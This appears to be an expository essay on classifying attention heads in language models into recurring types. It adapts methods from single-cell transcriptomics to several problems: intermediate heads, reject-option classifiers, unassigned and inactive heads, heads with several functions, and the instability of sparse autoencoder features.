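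In *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas*, Tasic, Yao and colleagues (2018) used a more explicit rule for 23,822 cells and 133 types. They split the cells at random into five groups, classified each group using the other four, and repeated this 100 times. The 21,195 cells that returned to their original cluster more than 90 times were core cells, and the other 2,627 were intermediate. Of the intermediate cells, 94.9% alternated between just two clusters, so most were close to one particular boundary rather than hard to classify in general.

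If many cells fall between two types, the boundary may be wrong. In the 2018 atlas, the three layer 4 types from 2016 became one type of 1,404 cells that varied continuously. Tasic and colleagues suggest that the change came from having more cells and better gene detection. The two ends of this type still differed about as much as the type differed from one of its neighbours, so merging did not remove the variation.

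Researchers could apply the same rule to attention heads, but each round should also use a different sample of text. The 100 rounds for cells vary the reference cells but keep each cell's own measurements the same. If a head's assigned type changes with the text but becomes stable as the samples get longer, the head was poorly measured. If it keeps alternating between exact and loose induction even on long samples, it is probably between the two.

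Such a head can have partial membership, for example 60% exact and 40% loose induction. It can also be assigned to a broader type. When Tasic and colleagues classified cells from another laboratory, they moved any cell with less than 80% confidence to successively broader groups until the confidence passed 80%. A head with probabilities of 55% for exact induction, 40% for loose induction and 5% for duplicate-token would be classified simply as an induction head, with 95% confidence. Both options assume that the taxonomy already contains the right types. A head of an undescribed type would get partial membership in types it doesn't belong to.

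Later studies can easily leave out intermediate cells. *Age-Related Gene Expression in the Frontal Cortex Suggests Synaptic Function Changes* reuses the 2016 data to find genes typical of each type, starting from only the core cells. That is reasonable for this purpose, but the same subset would give misleading results in a study of how sharply the types are separated.

Tasic and colleagues also removed whole clusters that looked like technical errors. Some had the signatures of two very different kinds of cell, which usually means that two cells were read as one. Others had unusually few detected genes and almost no genes that distinguished them from other clusters. Two clusters contained only cells labelled by a virus injection, and the team suspected that the procedure had made those cells look different. Removing attention heads because they have the signatures of two types would be a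 mistake. Researchers don't accidentally read two heads as one, so such a head probably does two jobs.

### Classifiers that can answer "unassigned"

Once a taxonomy exists, researchers will want to label the components of new models automatically, and the classifier needs an option to leave a component unlabelled. Abdelaal, Michielsen and colleagues (2019) tested 22 classifiers on 27 datasets in *A comparison of automatic cell identification methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data*. Some had a rejection option, which leaves a cell unlabelled when the confidence of the prediction is too low.

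The share of unlabelled cells depended heavily on how fine the types were. The best classifier overall was a support vector machine, which separates groups with flat boundaries. On mouse brain cells, the version with a rejection option left 1.1% unlabelled with 16 types and 19.8% with 92. More reference data also lowered the share. On a different dataset, it fell from 28.9% with about 460 reference cells to 1.3% with about 45,000, while accuracy on the labelled cells barely changed. The share of unassigned heads is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the level of the tree and the size of the reference set.

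Abdelaal and colleagues also tested whether the classifiers would reject a cell type missing from their training data. They removed all T cells from the training data for a set of blood cells, then used the classifiers to label T cells. The support vector machine labelled almost all of them as B cells, even though it had the option to reject them. When they removed only one branch of T cells, called CD4+, it rejected 76% of those cells, because two groups from the other branch, CD8+, seemed equally likely matches. When they also removed one of those two groups, it rejected only 11% of the CD4+ cells.

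The classifier failed because it measured confidence by comparing the known types with one another. Suppose a taxonomy contains only induction and previous-token heads, both equally common, and the new head is a successor head. Its measurements might have a probability density of $10^{-6}$ under the induction type and $10^{-9}$ under the previous-token type. The probability of induction is then

$$\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-6}+10^{-9}}\approx 0.999,$$

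although the head fits neither type. Researchers should add a second condition, for example that the head is at least as close to the centre of the type as 95% of known members are. This will wrongly reject about 5% of true members, but it can catch heads that are unlike anything in the taxonomy.

Researchers can test the classifier's rejection option by hiding a type they already know. If they remove every induction head from the reference set and the classifier then labels a new model's induction heads as duplicate-token heads instead of rejecting them, it would probably mislabel undescribed types too. *Uncertainty-aware single-cell annotation with a hierarchical reject option* lists incomplete reference data and incomplete marker lists among the causes of uncertain labels, and an early taxonomy of heads will have both problems.

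### Looking for types among the unassigned heads

Researchers can look for undescribed types by pooling the unassigned heads from all their training runs and clustering them again. A group with members from every run is a candidate type to test in new runs.

A group whose components all come from one run may be peculiar to that run. Majeed and colleagues tested for such groups when they compared their nerve cells with 169 cells that other researchers had traced. They resampled the traced cells so that both datasets were the same size, pooled the two datasets and divided the pool into more and more clusters. Even with 26 clusters, none came entirely from one dataset.

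Small clusters of attention heads will often come from a single run by chance. If four runs contribute equally and heads fall into clusters at random, the probability that all $n$ heads in a cluster come from the same run is $4^{-(n-1)}$. This is 25% for two heads, 6% for three and 0.4% for five. A pair of similar heads from one run is therefore weak evidence that the run is unusual, especially if there are dozens of clusters. Researchers should also search the other runs for near matches already assigned to a type, since a counterpart could have landed just inside that type's boundary.

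### Heads that are inactive only some of the time

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could switch off about 12% of heads on average with little effect on accuracy. The heads they could switch off changed with every input, so in principle every head could be inactive about 12% of the time.

The figure also depends on how well the model tolerates losing heads. The best criterion allowed about 8% of heads to be switched off in the base version of OLMo-2-7B, but 19% to 21% in three fine-tuned versions. Yet fine-tuning hardly changed the distribution of scores on any of the head-activity measures tested. The fine-tuned models seem to have been more robust to losing heads, at least in their accuracy on this exam, without having many more quiet heads.

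For a taxonomy, it seems better to call a head inactive only if its output is small on nearly all texts in a broad sample, such as 95% of them. The size of a head's output relative to its layer's average is a fairly steady measure. In the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B, the cutoff that flagged 15% of heads was between 0.44 and 0.47 times the layer average on each of three benchmarks. When heads were flagged by their attention to the first token instead, the cutoff ranged from 0.08 to 0.27, and the flagged heads were mostly in late layers on one benchmark and often in early layers on another.

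A head that is active on only a few texts may be poorly measured. Majeed and colleagues dropped any cell for which they detected fewer than five barcode molecules (the tags that trace its fibres) outside the visual area they were studying. Researchers could similarly require a head to be active on a minimum number of tokens before they try to give it a type.

### A head with three jobs

One of the clearest examples of a head with several jobs is in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work identified it as a "line width" head, which helps the model track the length of the current line by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues examined the head on broad text and found two more behaviours. The tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It often does the same in long words, for example from "ability" to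 "interpret" in "interpretability".

To check that these were different behaviours for the head and not just different-looking tokens, Luger and colleagues collected the token pairs that produced its largest outputs and applied principal component analysis separately to the queries, keys and outputs. The three behaviours formed separate clusters each time. Most of the further examples they browsed also fitted one of the three. This is good evidence, although they treat the cluster plots as a source of hypotheses and not as a test. A stronger test, which they have not done, would be to build three heads that each perform one behaviour and together reproduce the original.

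Even here, the description of a single behaviour was incomplete. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, even though the tokenizer splits all years from 1000 to 1999 and nothing in the individual examples had suggested an exception.

A system that gives each head one label handles this head badly. Two of its three behaviours involve attending one token back, so a broad attention score might classify it as a weak previous-token head. It could even be a core member of that type, assigned to it in all 100 rounds. A head can get the same label every time even if the label describes only part of what it does.

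The alternative is to classify behaviours instead of heads, so that one head can have several entries. This would also make recurrence easier to detect. In another training run, one head might join split years while a second joins split words. Neither would closely match the head in Claude Haiku 3.5, but both behaviours would recur. However, it is hard to decide how many behaviours there are. Joining split years and joining split words could both be described as joining the pieces of a split token, and the evidence for separating them is the cluster plots and the different features involved. Behaviours therefore need the same tests for splitting and merging as types do.

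### A head that researchers can only partly explain

Luger and colleagues also studied a middle-layer head that attends mostly between names of places, people and teams. They noticed that it seemed to avoid obvious associations. For instance, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, instead of Modrić, who did.

Luger and colleagues describe an attention head that attends less from a country's name to that country's own cities than to foreign ones, which they call same-set suppression. They tested it on 185 sentences that listed five cities and stated that all of them were in a particular country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with the 20% expected if it had picked a city at random. The head's weights explain this result. Before the head acts,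 the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys, the cosine is −0.47 for the country's own cities and close to zero for cities in other countries.

On ordinary text, though, the rule explained only some of what the head did. Some examples didn't involve places, and others involved places in the same region. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27, so the effect is real but smaller than in the first comparison.

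The 98% result shows that the head can do this, but not how much of its work this accounts for. A record for such a head should include both the test result and an estimate of that share. To estimate it, researchers could draw a random sample of ordinary text, weight each attention link by the size of the output it produces, and report the share that the rule predicts. Until that share is high, the head should count as partly explained, even though it passed the controlled test almost perfectly.

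### Behaviours spread across several heads

Some heads may be hard to describe because each performs only part of a behaviour. In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for this in an 18-layer language model. They trained a replacement for an attention layer in which each of 100,000 learned features could combine the attention patterns of several heads, then another in which each feature had to use a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated.

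They also trained one sparse autoencoder on the values of the heads in two layers together, and a separate autoencoder for each layer. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features to reach the same error, which they consider significant evidence that some representations span layers.

Both comparisons are indirect. A feature that can use any mixture of heads has more freedom than one restricted to a single head, so some improvement was likely anyway. The two layers in the second experiment had the clearest induction heads, so a joint feature might have described the same information passing through two similar heads, without either head depending on the other. Jermyn and colleagues present the work as preliminary. In 2026, Luger and colleagues, including several of the same people, still suspected that some behaviours are spread across heads but had no confirmed example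 in a real language model.

Some heads may make little sense individually but be interpretable as a group. In a convincing example, the group's combined attention would follow a simple rule on new text. If researchers find such a group, the taxonomy could list it as a unit. For now, this possibility isn't a good reason to abandon head types, because the learned features for induction relied mainly on heads already known to be induction heads.

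### Using learned features as the unit

Another remedy is to classify learned features, such as those from sparse autoencoders, instead of heads. Each feature is supposed to respond to one thing, which would remove the problem of heads with several functions, but the features also have to recur across networks.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with different random seeds on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B. Each autoencoder had 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared across seeds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break down a model's activity, not a universal list of what it uses.

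In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in GPT-2. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer, and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. A stricter cosine cutoff would lower the stable share and raise the unstable one. More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

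The unstable features had little individual effect. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often, but removing the stable ones still affected the model's predictions much more. Yet the unstable features were not just noise, because together they occupied a similar region of the model's activity space in every run, though each run divided that region differently. In a simulation with 100 known features, 20 of them confined to a single plane, the autoencoders found the other 80 almost every time, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Researchers might therefore be able to assign a type to the shared region even when its individual features don't recur.

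Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Hardly any features were stable, but automatically generated explanations of the features could still score well. So a convincing description of a leftover component is weak evidence that the component is real.

These figures show how repeatable the method is, but they don't measure recurrence across networks, because every autoencoder in a comparison was trained on activations from the same language model. Features from separately trained models would also vary because the models themselves differ. Switching to features also creates a new set of components that fit no type. For now, features seem more useful for separating the behaviours of a head than for replacing heads as the entries in the taxonomy.

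### The trouble with a "miscellaneous" type

The heads left over after classification may not share a function, even if they are grouped under one name. In *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, Naufil (2026) removed heads one at a time from the last 12 layers of Aya-23, a multilingual model, and tested each altered model on the same 500 questions in English and Hindi. Naufil calls heads whose removal affected neither language "miscellaneous heads" and suggests three explanations: they might serve a language that wasn't tested, respond to patterns missing from the questions, or act as backups for other heads.

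These explanations would put the heads in different categories, so the name describes a test result, not a kind of head. The test could also miss small effects. If removing a head changes the answer to one question in 1,000, a test of 500 questions has about a 61% chance of missing the change.

A miscellaneous type can recur in every model, like the "multigram" heads in Wang, Hoogland and colleagues' runs, simply because every model has heads that fit no other type. Researchers can avoid being misled by this by checking whether the members resemble one another more than they resemble heads of other types. They should also name the category after what happened, such as "no effect on 500 English and Hindi questions", and record the reason for each head where they know it.

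### Counting the leftovers

Suppose researchers classify all 576 heads in four training runs of GPT-2 small. The figures here are invented, including the average rise in the model's loss from removing one head.

| Group | Heads | Share of all heads | Share of active heads | Average rise in loss | Share of summed rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 410 | 71% | 76% | 0.010 | 59% |
| Intermediate | 80 | 14% | 15% | 0.010 | 12% |
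| Unassigned | 50 | 9% | 9% | 0.040 | 29% |
| Inactive | 36 | 6% | – | 0 | 0% |

The researchers could report typing 71% of all heads or 76% of active ones. The share of active heads would rise to 91% if they also gave each intermediate head the broader type that contains its two candidates. All three figures are correct, so a report should give the four counts and let readers calculate the share they need.

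The counts still don't measure how much of the model's behaviour the taxonomy covers. In this example, unassigned heads are 9% of the total but account for 29% of the summed rise in loss. If removing an unassigned head raised the loss by only 0.001 on average, the same 50 heads would account for 1%. Either could happen in practice, since Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable features mattered little, while Bali and colleagues found some evidence that unstable heads in late layers matter more than their neighbours.

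Since other heads can take over when one is missing, researchers should also remove all the unassigned heads in a run together, about 12 in this example, and compare the damage with what happens when they remove the same number of core heads from the same layers. Counting how many of the 50 came from each run would also help. If 35 came from one run, the most likely explanation would be something unusual about that run or its measurements. If they were spread evenly and 14 of them formed a cluster with members from all four runs, researchers should look for a new type among those 14 first.
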